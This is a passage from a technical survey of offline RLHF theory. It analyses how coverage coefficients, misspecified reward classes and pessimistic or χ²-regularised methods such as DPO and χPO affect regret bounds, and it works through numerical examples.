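Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C. The annotator prefers B to C with a probability of about 27%. When that happens, maximum likelihood typically gives the first feature a positive weight, and the greedy learner chooses A or B instead of D, losing at least 1. The greedy learner's expected regret exceeds 0.1 for every n above 1, and is about 0.27 when n is large. The pessimistic learner's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With C as the reference, D's coefficient is about 1, but A's is about √n, which cancels the 1/√n in ρ. In simulations with 10 to 500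 comparisons, the maximum-likelihood weights converged in the norm defined by Σ, but the greedy policy stayed poor.

The pessimistic rule is harder to apply to a neural network whose features also change during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model plays a similar role. They also analyze rewards that depend smoothly but nonlinearly on their parameters. In this case, their error bound has a term that does not vanish as n grows, even when the reward class contains the true reward. They leave open whether a better analysis could remove this term.

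### Coverage of responses that nobody compared

In the four-response example, D is the best response but never appears in a comparison, so its density ratio is infinite. Its feature coverage is still almost perfect, because D differs from C in the same way as A differs from B. If the reward is linear, comparing A with B is as informative as comparing D with C.

Conversely, a small density ratio does guarantee good feature coverage. Suppose the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the data policy, which is also the baseline. The change-of-distribution inequality for centered errors then gives ‖v‖ ≤ √((C(π) − 1)/2). *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes that even when every response has positive probability, guarantees can remain weak if Σ has small eigenvalues, meaning that compared responses differ very little in some direction.

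A learner that relies on linearity can make errors that can't be detected from its data. Suppose the true reward of D is −0.5 instead of 0.1. The comparisons do not change, and a linear model still fits them perfectly, including any held-out ones. With enough data, the pessimistic learner chooses D and loses 0.5 relative to C. More generally, Steier writes that if coverage is good but the features are wrong, the learner confidently fits the wrong function, and pessimism does not protect against the resulting bias.

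The data-averaged approximation error is zero in this modified example, so multiplying it by a coverage coefficient can't give a valid bound on the regret. Finite density ratios would rule this out, because the data would eventually include the policy's responses. Under feature coverage alone, a guarantee needs an assumption about responses outside the data, such as a bound on the sup-norm error. A good fit does not establish this assumption. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* points out that fitting a linear layer on a frozen neural network does not show that the true reward is linear in that network's features.

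### The multiplier when the reward is only nearly linear

Suppose that some weights θ° satisfy

r(x, y) = θ°·φ(x, y) + c(x) + e(x, y), with |e(x, y)| ≤ ε for every prompt and response.

The term c(x) cancels when the learner compares two responses to the same prompt, so the true reward difference is θ°·z + η, where η = e(x, y₁) − e(x, y₂) and |η| ≤ 2ε.

To isolate approximation error, suppose that the learner observes reward differences directly, has unlimited data, and fits them by least squares. If Σ is invertible, the fitted weights are

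θ_LS = θ° + Σ⁻¹E[zη].

Let v be the feature difference between a policy π and a baseline policy. The learner estimates the advantage of π as θ_LS·v, but the true advantage is θ°·v + E_π[e] − E_base[e]. Hence

estimated advantage − true advantage = E[(vᵀΣ⁻¹z)η] − (E_π[e] − E_base[e]).

The last bracket is at most 2ε in absolute value. The first term is at most 2ε times the mean of |vᵀΣ⁻¹z|. A mean absolute value never exceeds the root mean square, which here is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹v) = ‖v‖. The estimated advantage is therefore off by at most

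2ε(1 + ‖v‖).

This derivation adapts a proof for directly observed rewards from *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019). In the modified four-response example, the bound is exact in the limit of many comparisons. After a constant shift, the closest linear function is off by 0.15 on all four rewards, and the coefficient of D relative to C is 1, so the bound is 2 × 0.15 × 2 = 0.6. The learner estimates that D is 0.1 better than C, but D is actually 0.5 worse, so the error is also 0.6.

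A greedy learner estimates the comparator's advantage over its output policy π̂ as zero or less. Applying the bound to this advantage shows that the learner's regret is at most 2ε(1 + ‖E_π̂[φ] − E_c[φ]‖), where E_c is the average under the comparator. As before, a guarantee made before π̂ is known requires all-policy coverage, here of feature directions. A pessimistic learner that subtracts 2ε‖v‖ from each estimated advantage has regret at most 4ε(1 + ‖v_c‖), so its guarantee requires coverage of the comparator only. This penalty requires a known bound on ε, whereas the original penalty ρ‖v‖ covers only estimation error.

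If e is zero, fitting differences removes the approximation error, as it does for finite classes. For linear classes, Lee and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts, the mean squared centered error has a leading term of order σ²d_C/N. Here σ² is the noise variance, N is the number of rated responses, and d_C ≤ d is the number of independent feature directions that vary between responses to the same prompt.

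### A direction present in 1% of comparisons

Suppose one feature records whether a response cites a source. In 1% of comparisons, exactly one of the two responses does, and the responses' other features differ in ways unrelated to this one. The entry of Σ for the citation feature is then 0.01. A policy that always cites a source differs from a baseline that never does by 1 in this feature, and has the same average for the others. Its coefficient is ‖v‖ = 1/√0.01 = 10. With ε = 0.02, the bound on the error of its estimated advantage is

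2 × 0.02 × (1 + 10) = 0.44.

The approximation error at any one response is at most 0.02, but the bound is 22 times as large.

The bound is loose in this case. The learner estimates the citation weight from pairs that show the full difference between citing and not citing, and the approximation error in each pair is at most 0.04, so the weight is off by at most 0.04 and the advantage by at most 0.08. In the derivation, |vᵀΣ⁻¹z| has a mean of 0.01 × 100 = 1 but a root mean square of 10.

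The bound is exact for a different dataset with the same Σ. Suppose the feature is the level of detail, and the two responses in every comparison differ by 0.1. An error of 0.04 in the reward difference changes the fitted weight by 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. If a policy raises the level of detail by 1, the estimated change in reward is also off by 0.4.

| Feature differences in the data | ‖v‖ | Bound | Largest possible error |
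|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1% of comparisons, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 in every comparison | 10 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The second dataset can lead to a bad choice even with unlimited data. Take three responses to one prompt, with detail levels of 0, 0.1 and 1.1 and true rewards of 0, 0.001 and −0.429. A line with slope −0.39 comes within 0.02 of all three rewards. If annotators compare only the first two responses, the fitted line has a slope of +0.01. The greedy learner then chooses the third response, which the fitted line predicts is 0.01 better than the second, but its true reward is 0.43 lower.

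Under sup-norm error, extrapolation is a bigger problem than rarity. Rarity matters more if we know only the average error, as in the earlier example with one rare response. If η has a root mean square of 0.04, it could still be 0.4 in the 1% of comparisons that involve citations, making the citation weight wrong by 0.4.

### What changes for the logistic likelihood

Annotators usually report only which response they prefer, so the learner fits choice probabilities instead of reward differences. Zhu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the logistic loss equals the entropy of the annotators' choices plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true choice probabilities to the fitted ones, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. Only the divergence depends on the weights, so maximum likelihood picks the weights that minimize it.

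Least squares can have a different best fit from the logistic loss because it penalizes an error of 1 in a reward difference equally, whatever the true difference is. Under the logistic loss, fitting a difference of 1 when the truth is 0 changes the predicted preference probability from 50% to 73%. Fitting 6 when the truth is 5 changes it only from 99.3% to 99.8% and adds about 1/49 as much to the loss. A misspecified logistic fit therefore favors accuracy on close comparisons over lopsided ones.

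The error bound changes too. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with the nearly linear reward above, and the learner's weights may include θ°. Using θ° instead of the true reward shifts each reward difference by at most 2ε. Since σ never has a slope above 1/4, this adds at most (2ε)²/8 = ε²/2 to the loss. Let Δ be the maximum-likelihood weights minus θ°. The loss has curvature of at least γ in the norm defined by Σ, so the loss at θ° exceeds the minimum by at least (γ/2)ΔᵀΣΔ. Combining the two gives √(ΔᵀΣΔ) ≤ ε/√γ, and the estimated advantage is off by at most

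2ε(1 + ‖v‖/(2√γ)).

The factor 1/(2√γ) is at least 1 and grows exponentially with the largest allowed reward difference M. It is about 1.5 for M = 2, 3.8 for M = 4 and 10 for M = 6. With ‖v‖ = 10, ε = 0.02 and M = 2, it raises the bound from 0.44 to 0.66. These are worst-case values, and the logistic fit isn't always less accurate than least squares. In the three-response example, both give the same slope because a single weight can match a single preference rate exactly.

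### The √d factor under a well-chosen design

With many features, a large coefficient is hard to avoid. The average of ‖z‖² over the compared pairs is exactly d, whatever the data, so even a policy whose feature difference resembles that of a typical compared pair has a coefficient of about √d.

Lattimore and colleagues study how well a learner can do if it chooses which actions to evaluate and observes their rewards without noise. They assume that every action's reward is within ε of a linear function of its features. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the best distribution over actions makes the largest squared feature norm, measured with the inverse feature covariance, equal to d, the number of features. Lattimore and colleagues use a distribution that keeps this value to at most 2d and includes at most 4d log log d + 16 actions. Least squares then predicts every action's reward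 to within ε(1 + √(2d)), and the action with the highest prediction is within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. For 4,096 features and ε = 0.02, the second bound is about 3.7, which is useless if rewards range from 0 to 1.

Better algorithms can't avoid this factor in general. For some feature sets with enough actions, finding an action within a distance τ > ε of the best requires an expected number of evaluations of at least

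½ exp((d − 1)ε²/(8τ²)).

With 4,096 features and τ = 5ε, this is about 390 million. The number grows exponentially with d unless τ is at least of order ε√d. Amortila and colleagues cite this lower bound, among others, as evidence that the multiplier is unavoidable under coverage conditions of this kind. When density ratios are bounded, however, a different regression method can remove it.

The √d factor appears when the learner needs accurate predictions for every action it might choose. Lattimore and colleagues note that on average over the distribution that produced the data, the mean squared error of least squares is of order d/n + ε², with no dimension factor on the approximation error. An offline learner can do much worse than √d because it cannot choose which data to collect. In the citation example, a single feature produces a coefficient of 10. A developer who can still collect comparisons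 could, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, ask annotators about pairs whose feature difference has the largest norm ‖z‖.

### The sharp factor for least squares

The citation example shows that the norm can greatly overstate the effect of sup-norm error. *Beyond Least Squares* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2025) identifies the Lebesgue constant Λ, a quantity from approximation theory, as the factor that governs least squares when the learner needs accurate predictions at every input. Λ is the largest absolute value that a least-squares fit with unlimited data can reach when the function being fitted has absolute value at most 1.

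The largest prediction error of least squares is at most (1 + Λ) times the smallest sup-norm error achievable in the linear class. For some target functions, the ratio of these errors is at least Λ − 1 or arbitrarily close to it. Λ never exceeds the largest feature norm and can be far smaller. That norm is at least √d for every data distribution. *Beyond Least Squares* lists values of Λ for several kinds of features, mostly for inputs distributed uniformly over an interval.

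| Features | Lebesgue constant |
|---|---|
| Polynomials | Proportional to d |
| Fourier features (sines and cosines) | At most of order log d |
| Splines and wavelets | Bounded as d grows |
| Indicators of separate groups | 1 for any data distribution |

The last row explains the citation example. If a feature only marks membership in a group, the fitted value for that group is an average over its members, and averaging can't amplify an error. A group that makes up 1% of the data has a feature norm of 10, but this increases only the estimation error.

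*Beyond Least Squares* proves that standard ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, either keeps nearly the same amplification or introduces a large error of its own. The paper instead proposes adding auxiliary features and penalizing only those, with penalties chosen to minimize the Lebesgue constant. For polynomials on an interval, this reduces the amplification from order d to a constant. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) extends the analysis to kernel methods, which in effect use infinitely many features. Its general bound on the amplification is the square root of an effective dimension, but for some periodic kernels the amplification grows only logarithmically as regularization weakens.

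These theorems concern direct regression on rewards. For least squares on reward differences, the corresponding quantity is the mean E|vᵀΣ⁻¹z| from the derivation above. Replacing ‖v‖ with this mean gives the tighter bound 2ε(1 + E|vᵀΣ⁻¹z|). A developer can estimate the mean without preference labels, using the features of the compared pairs and of responses sampled from the two policies.

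## General reward classes learned from comparisons of whole trajectories

A neural network whose features change during training has no fixed feature covariance, so we cannot build the ellipsoid of plausible weights used in the linear case. Zhan and colleagues replace the ellipsoid with a set of reward functions that explain the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one. Their regret bound requires the data to cover only the comparator policy, but it assumes that the reward class contains the true reward. Without this assumption, the proof leaves an extra term, which is the error of the closest function in the class under the policy that the learner outputs. Whether a coverage coefficient multiplies this term depends on how we measure approximation error.

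### Planning against the least favorable reward

A trajectory τ has H steps. For a language model, it is a prompt with its complete response. The true reward r(τ) lies between 0 and r_max and may depend arbitrarily on the whole trajectory. The dataset contains n pairs of trajectories, and the probability that the annotator prefers one to the other is an increasing function Φ of their reward difference. The learner knows how actions change the state, which is trivial for text because each action appends a token.

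For a policy π and a candidate reward function q, let

G(π, q) = E_π[q(τ)] − E_ref[q(τ)]

be the gain of π over a fixed reference distribution of trajectories. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit a reward function to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of the maximum. These functions form the confidence set.
3. For each policy, find the smallest gain G(π, q) that any function in the set assigns to it. Output the policy whose smallest gain is largest.

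The third step makes the learner pessimistic. If the data contain little information about a policy's trajectories, the functions in the set differ on those trajectories, and at least one function is likely to give the policy a low gain.

Subtracting the reference's mean reward removes the constant that comparisons cannot determine. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that produced one of the two trajectories in each pair as the reference, because the learner can estimate its mean reward from the dataset.

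The third step is computationally hard in general. As a practical substitute, Zhan and colleagues suggest adding the log-likelihood to the objective as a penalty, then alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward function.

### A coefficient defined by reward differences

The coverage coefficient in their bound compares two errors of the same candidate q. One is the amount by which q underrates the gain of a policy π, and the other is its error on the compared pairs:

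C_r(π) = max over q of [G(π, r) − G(π, q)] / √E[((r(τ₀) − r(τ₁)) − (q(τ₀) − q(τ₁)))²].

The maximum is over the reward class, and the average in the denominator is over the pairs (τ₀, τ₁) in the data distribution. C_r is zero if the ratio is never positive. Both errors depend only on reward differences, so adding a constant to q changes neither. If some q agrees with r on every compared pair but underrates π, the denominator is zero and C_r is infinite.

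Suppose the reference is the distribution of τ₁. Then

C_r(π) ≤ √C_tr(π),

where C_tr(π) is the largest ratio between the probability of a trajectory under π and its probability under the distribution of τ₀. This follows from the largest-ratio form of the change-of-distribution inequality. When the class contains all functions of the trajectory, C_r can be of the same order as √C_tr. It can be much smaller for a restricted class, and for linear rewards it never exceeds the feature coverage coefficient.

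C_r is also zero when π has the same trajectory distribution as the reference, so a policy that produced the reference trajectories needs no further coverage to serve as the comparator.

### The bound when the class contains the true reward

Assume that r belongs to the class and that every function in the class takes values between 0 and r_max. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret against any comparator π_c is at most

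c · C_r(π_c) · κ · √(log(𝒩/δ)/n),

where c is a universal constant. The other factors have the following meanings.

- C_r(π_c) measures coverage of the comparator. No coefficient of the output policy appears.
- κ is 1/γ, where γ is the smallest slope of Φ over the allowed reward differences, as in the linear case.
- 𝒩 measures the size of the class. For finitely many functions it can be taken as their number, and for linear rewards with d features log 𝒩 is of order d, up to logarithms.
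- n is the number of comparisons.

For the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 5 when r_max = 1 and about 150 when r_max = 5. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, r_max equals the trajectory length H, and κ grows exponentially with H. Zhan and colleagues avoid this growth in a separate analysis, in which annotators compare single actions in the same state, assuming optimal play afterwards. κ then depends on the largest difference a single action can make, which is often much smaller than the total reward.

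When the comparator is the policy that generated the reference trajectories, the bound is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as that policy. This guarantee also assumes that the reward class contains the true reward.

### The same proof for a limited reward class

The proof uses the assumption that r belongs to the class only to ensure that the confidence set contains r. The two lemmas that relate likelihood to reward error hold for every function in the class, whether or not the true reward is one of them. The derivation below repeats the proof without the assumption, which extends the theorem beyond what Zhan and colleagues state.

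Let f be the function in the class closest to r, and suppose the slack is wide enough for the confidence set to contain f. Let q_c be the function in the set that gives the comparator its smallest gain, and π̂ the output policy. Then

1. G(π̂, f) is at least the smallest gain of π̂ over the set, because f is in the set.
2. The smallest gain of π̂ is at least the smallest gain of π_c, because π̂ maximizes the smallest gain. The latter equals G(π_c, q_c).

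Hence G(π̂, f) ≥ G(π_c, q_c). The regret is G(π_c, r) − G(π̂, r), so

regret ≤ [G(π_c, r) − G(π_c, q_c)] + [G(π̂, f) − G(π̂, r)].

The first bracket is at most C_r(π_c) · ρ by the definition of C_r, where ρ is the radius of the confidence set, the largest root mean square error on reward differences of any function in the set. The second bracket is how much f overestimates the output policy's gain. If the class contains r, then f = r and this bracket is zero, which recovers the original proof.

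Suppose the sup-norm error is at most ε, so |f(τ) − r(τ)| ≤ ε for every trajectory τ. The second bracket is a difference between two averages of f − r, so it is at most 2ε. This bound holds for every policy, including one whose trajectories never appear in the data.

For data-averaged error, let ε_d be the root mean square error of f on the reward differences in the data. Suppose that both trajectories in a pair come independently from one distribution, which is also the reference. The change-of-distribution inequality then gives

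G(π̂, f) − G(π̂, r) ≤ √((C(π̂) − 1)/2) · ε_d,

where C(π̂) is the mean-square density ratio for whole trajectories. As with greedy choice, a guarantee made in advance must replace C(π̂) with its worst case.

*Taming the Monster Every Context* similarly replaces the true reward with a function from the class. Its analysis uses the true reward only in a lemma about evaluating policies, so the misspecified version changes that lemma and adds a term for the sup-norm error.

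### How wide the confidence set must be

The radius ρ also depends on the approximation error. As in the linear case, using f instead of the true reward adds at most ε²/2 to the expected logistic loss per comparison. Over n comparisons, the log-likelihood of f can therefore be about nε²/2 lower than that of the true reward. The original slack is a constant times log(𝒩/δ), which does not grow in proportion to n.

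For a class of a million functions and δ = 0.05, log(𝒩/δ) is about 17. If ε = 0.02, the expected drop is at most 2 for 10,000 comparisons but can reach 200 for a million. A slack that is large enough for the smaller dataset may therefore exclude f from the confidence set for the larger one. The set would still contain functions that fit the data well on average, but their errors under π̂ might be much larger than 2ε.

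To keep f in the set, the learner can use a slack of order log(𝒩/δ) + nε². The radius is then at most a constant times κ(√(log(𝒩/δ)/n) + ε), and with unlimited data the bound in terms of sup-norm error becomes

regret ≤ (c κ C_r(π_c) + 2) · ε.

Approximation error thus still has a multiplier, but the multiplier depends only on the comparator. The corresponding bound for data-averaged error is

regret ≤ [c κ C_r(π_c) + √((C(π̂) − 1)/2)] · ε_d.

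In both cases, the learner must know an upper bound on the approximation error to set the slack.

A finite C_r is also weaker evidence of coverage when the class is misspecified. Every function in the class has an error of at least ε_d on the compared pairs, so C_r is at most 2r_max/ε_d, even for a policy whose trajectories never appear in the data. The product C_r(π_c) · ρ can still be as large as the whole range of possible losses.

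### An error that every function in the class shares

The dependence on the output policy is not just a weakness of the proof. The earlier example of a rare, overrated response illustrates this in its simplest form, which has one prompt and two responses. The good response makes up 99% of the data and the bad one 1%. The good response's true reward is 0.4 higher, but the only function in the reward class rates the bad response 0.1 higher.

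The confidence set contains only this function, whatever the slack, so there is no disagreement to penalize. The learner always gives the bad response, for a regret of 0.4, even though the data cover the good response almost perfectly. The function's root mean square error on reward differences is about 0.070, and C_r for the policy that always gives the good response is about 0.071. A bound with only the comparator's coefficient would incorrectly limit the regret to their product, 0.005. The bound also needs a term for the function's error under the output policy, which is 0.495.

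The guarantee of matching the reference fails too. A policy that reproduced the data would lose 0.004 on average, because it would give the bad response only 1% of the time.

Suppose the set also contains a second function that is within 0.05 of the true reward for both responses and rates the good response at least 0.3 higher. As long as both functions are in the set, any policy that gives the bad response more often than it appears in the data has a negative gain under the second function, and any policy that gives it less often has a negative gain under the first. The learner therefore matches the response frequencies in the data and loses 0.004. Once the data rule out the first function, the learner always gives the good response.

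A confidence set thus protects against errors on which its members disagree. If the set contains f and f has small sup-norm error, then f disagrees with any badly wrong member, but a small data-averaged error does not guarantee this.

The penalty based on density ratios avoids this limitation because it depends on each policy's own coverage, even when all the candidate functions agree. In the example with one function, the policy that always gives the bad response has a fitted gain of 0.099 and a penalty of 0.495. If the learner can randomize, the policy that reproduces the data has the highest penalized value.

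A learner can also combine the two forms of pessimism by maximizing

(smallest gain of π over the confidence set) − √((C(π) − 1)/2) · ε_d.

The added penalty is at least as large as the amount by which f overrates π. The output policy's coefficient then cancels, as it does for the penalized estimator in one-step problems, and

regret ≤ C_r(π_c) · ρ + √((C(π_c) − 1)/2) · ε_d.

Both terms depend only on the comparator. But the learner needs the value of ε_d and a way to compute trajectory probabilities under the data distribution, neither of which the original algorithm requires.

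### Replacing the confidence set with a penalty on fit

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, use the same coefficient C_r for prompts and responses but have no hard boundary between plausible and implausible reward functions. For each policy, an adversary chooses the reward function that minimizes

(average logistic loss of q) + η · G(π, q),

and the learner picks the policy for which this minimum is largest. The weight η controls pessimism: the larger it is, the more fit the adversary will sacrifice to lower the policy's gain. The full objective also rewards the policy for a weighted form of entropy, which lets Rashidinejad and Tian reduce the whole procedure to a single minimization under some conditions on the reward class.

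Their guarantee depends on n in the same way as that of Zhan and colleagues, but C_r appears squared because η is set without knowledge of C_r. It likewise requires coverage of the comparator only and assumes that the reward class contains the true reward. The proof uses this last assumption in one step, where the true reward is one of the adversary's options.

Substituting f at that step adds two terms to the bound: the amount by which f overrates the output policy, as before, and the extra loss of f divided by η, which is about ε²/(2η) for a sup-norm error of ε. Rashidinejad and Tian set the weight η proportional to 1/√n, so the second term grows like √n and the bound eventually becomes useless. If η instead stops shrinking once it is of order ε, the remaining terms are proportional to ε. As with the one-step penalty, some pessimism has to remain however much data there is.

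### Coverage per step and per trajectory

Work on multi-step offline learning usually measures coverage one step at a time. The per-step coefficient C_st(π) is the largest density ratio for any state–action pair at any step. It never exceeds C_tr, and Zhan and colleagues state that for any C ≥ 1 there are problems with C_st = C and C_tr = Cᴴ. (The instance in their proof actually has an infinite C_tr.)

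The per-trajectory ratio can equal Cᴴ exactly. This happens when there is one state, the policy always takes action a, and the data policy takes a with probability 1/C at each step, independently of earlier steps. The ratio is then C at each step and Cᴴ for the trajectory in which every action is a. For C = 2 and H = 20, the per-trajectory ratio is about a million and its square root is 1,024.

One might hope that the smaller coefficient is enough when the reward is a sum of per-step rewards. Zhan and colleagues show that it is not. In the two-step version of their counterexample, there is one state with actions a and b, and half the trajectories in the data are ab and half are ba. The true reward is one of two functions:

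| Trajectory | Share of the data | Total reward, function 1 | Total reward, function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| ba | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| aa | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each action appears half the time at each step, so C_st is 2 for the optimal policy under either function. But under both functions, each outcome of every comparison has probability 1/2, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Any policy's regrets under the two functions sum to 2, so whatever policy a learner outputs has regret of at least 1 under one of them. If annotators had rated each action separately, a few ratings would have been enough to tell the functions apart.

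Zhan and colleagues also prove that, for any C > 1 and a large enough dataset, there is a problem with C_tr ≤ C on which the expected regret is at least of order √((C − 1)/n). Their upper bound's dependence on C_tr and n is therefore nearly optimal without further assumptions about the data or the reward.

The counterexample depends on unusual data in which the second action is always the opposite of the first, although the state has not changed. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study data from a Markov policy, which chooses each action using only the current state. A Markov policy with the same action frequencies would also produce aa and bb, and comparisons involving them would reveal the true reward.

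Their main lemma applies to any error function g that is a sum of per-step terms. If the data come from a Markov policy, then for every Markov policy π

E_π[|g(τ)|] ≤ constant × √(H³ · C_st(π) · E_data[g(τ)²]).

The errors at different steps could cancel on the data trajectories but add up under π. The proof limits this effect using states that appear often in the data. Given such a state, the earlier steps of the trajectory are independent of the later ones. If the accumulated error up to that state varied a lot, the later errors could not reliably cancel it, and the total error on the data would be large. States where the accumulated error varies a lot must therefore be rare in the data, and π can visit them at most C_st times as often.

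The lemma does not require the reward class to contain the true reward, so it can also bound approximation error. If r and f are both sums of per-step terms, the multiplier of ε_d still depends on the output policy π̂, but it falls from order √C_tr(π̂) to order √(H³C_st(π̂)). In the example with C = 2 and 20 steps, it falls from about 1,024 to about 126, ignoring constants.

Bounds on estimation error also depend on whether the policy is chosen greedily or pessimistically. Jia and colleagues show that a policy maximizing the maximum-likelihood reward has low regret if the data cover both that policy and the optimal one at each step. The pessimistic algorithm in Ren and Xie's *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) needs per-step coverage of the optimal policy only. It fits rewards and a value function together, and the leading term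 of its regret is of order H²√(C_st/n), up to logarithms and constants of the preference model. The bound allows for errors in the value function class but assumes that the reward class contains the true reward.

Per-step coverage is no longer enough when the total reward is not a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, where the data record only whether the whole task succeeded. They construct a family of such H-step tasks with C_st ≤ 2 in which any learner needs at least about 2ᴴ⁻² trajectories to bring its expected loss below 1/8. For 20 steps, this is about 262,000 trajectories. Guessing an H-digit binary code is a problem of this kind. Random guesses get each digit right half the time, but almost all of them fail, and a failure does not show which digits were wrong. A proof has a similar reward if one invalid step makes the whole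 proof invalid.

The per-step coverage coefficient is also no smaller than the per-trajectory one for language models that treat each token as a step. Jia and colleagues point out that the state is then the entire text so far. Two different texts never lead to the same state, so the last state and action identify the whole response, and the ratio at that step equals the per-trajectory ratio. The per-step coefficient is more useful in tasks such as robotics, where many different histories lead to the same state.

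## Direct preference optimization with a limited policy class

The pessimistic methods above fit reward functions to the comparisons and then search for a policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It still fits a reward function, because every policy implies one. The policies a network can represent therefore determine a reward class, and that class may not contain the true reward.

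### The reward class inside a policy class

The second stage of RLHF usually maximizes a penalized value,

V(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is a reference policy, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, and KL is the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence over prompts. The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. For a reward function q, the best of all possible policies is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(q(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

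where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for q gives

q(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry probability. DPO puts the first term, the implicit reward of π, into the likelihood and maximizes over policies.

Suppose β = 0.1, and a policy doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another. The implicit rewards are then about 0.07 and −0.07, so the predicted preference for the first response is only 53%. A 73% preference requires a reward difference of 1, so the policy would have to change the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000.

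If the policy class contains every policy, the implicit rewards include every reward function up to a shift for each prompt. DPO then finds the same policy as the two-stage method. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompt–response pairs, so it can represent only some combinations of implicit rewards.

### Coverage for DPO and for the two-stage method

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare the coverage that the two methods need. They assume that the compared responses come from π_ref and measure regret in the penalized value. Let ε be the mean squared error of the fitted reward on responses from π_ref. For DPO, the fitted reward is the implicit one. Their bounds are

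- DPO regret ≤ constant × C_glo · √ε
- two-stage regret ≤ constant × C_KL · √ε.

C_glo is the largest density ratio π/π_ref over all policies, so the first bound requires π_ref to cover every policy. C_KL is the largest ratio over policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref. Both theorems take ε as given, so ε can include approximation error.

The factor C_glo comes from changing the distribution of two responses at once, one from the optimal policy and one from the learned policy. Applying the change-of-distribution inequality to each response separately gives 2√(C_glo · ε) instead. For C_glo = 100, this reduces the multiplier of √ε from 100 to 20.

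Song and colleagues also prove that a small ε guarantees nothing for DPO without all-policy coverage. Their example has one prompt and three responses, the third of which π_ref never gives. After a constant shift of the rewards, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities of the first two by exp(r/β). Now take a policy whose implicit reward is 0.05 too low for both. With β = 0.1, it gives each of them exp(−0.5), or 61%, of its optimal probability, and the remaining 39% goes to the third response. The KL divergence is then infinite and the penalized value is −∞, although the root mean square error on the data is 0.05. (A language model gives every response some probability, so in practice the divergence would be large but finite.)

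Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that DPO might never output such a policy. In this simple version, the comparisons do not rule the policy out, because both implicit rewards are off by the same amount. Their difference is therefore exact, and the policy fits the data as well as the optimal one does.

The two-stage method avoids this failure if its fitted reward never exceeds some constant R in absolute value. The learned policy scores at least as well as π_ref on the penalized fitted value, so its KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R/β. The bound holds because the second stage computes the penalty on the policy's own responses, whereas DPO controls probabilities only on the responses in the dataset.

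The coefficient C_KL can still be very large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL-penalized optimum can raise a rare response's probability by a factor of up to exp(20), or about 485 million. Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak for a useful guarantee under single-policy coverage.

They also propose a hybrid that adds a KL penalty to DPO, computed on unlabeled samples from the current policy. In a summarization test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the hybrid had a lower KL divergence than DPO (about 49 versus 69) and a higher win rate as judged by GPT-4 (50.5% versus 44.4%).

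### Adding a χ² penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtain a single-policy guarantee by changing one function in DPO. Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), replaces log z with

φ(z) = z + log z, where z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x).

The implicit reward becomes βφ(z). The policy is then the optimum for a stronger penalty, β times the sum of the KL divergence and the χ² divergence, which is

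½ E_ref[(z − 1)²] = (C(π) − 1)/2.

Here C(π) is the mean-square density ratio from the first section, with π_ref as the data distribution. The new penalty therefore increases with the same coefficient that bounds how much a reward error on the data can matter under π. The KL term is included because, with a χ² penalty alone, the best policy may give some responses zero probability, and the formula for the implicit reward then fails.

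If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL-penalized optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000. With the added χ² penalty, the factor is at most 1 + 1/β = 11.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with one prompt and four responses. The table below uses n = 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.05. The two candidate reward functions differ only in which of the responses "good" and "bad" has reward 1 and which has reward 0. For any n of at least 2, there is at least a 6% chance that the dataset contains neither response, in which case the learner may pick the wrong function.

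| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.3% | 99.4% |
| Good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| Other | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Compared with always giving the baseline response, DPO loses about 0.48 and χPO about 0.003. A larger β would make DPO safer, but would also keep it closer to π_ref when the fitted reward is right. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to the example and show that DPO's regret can remain at least of order 1/log n for every β, while χPO's falls like 1/√n.

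In a summarization test with a one-billion-parameter model, χPO and DPO had similar win rates after one epoch with β = 0.05 (56.5% and 55.8%). With β = 0.005, χPO's win rate was 50.6% and DPO's was 14.7%. These runs used a modified φ with additional tuned parameters, so they do not test the exact algorithm in the theorem.

### The single-policy bound and its assumption

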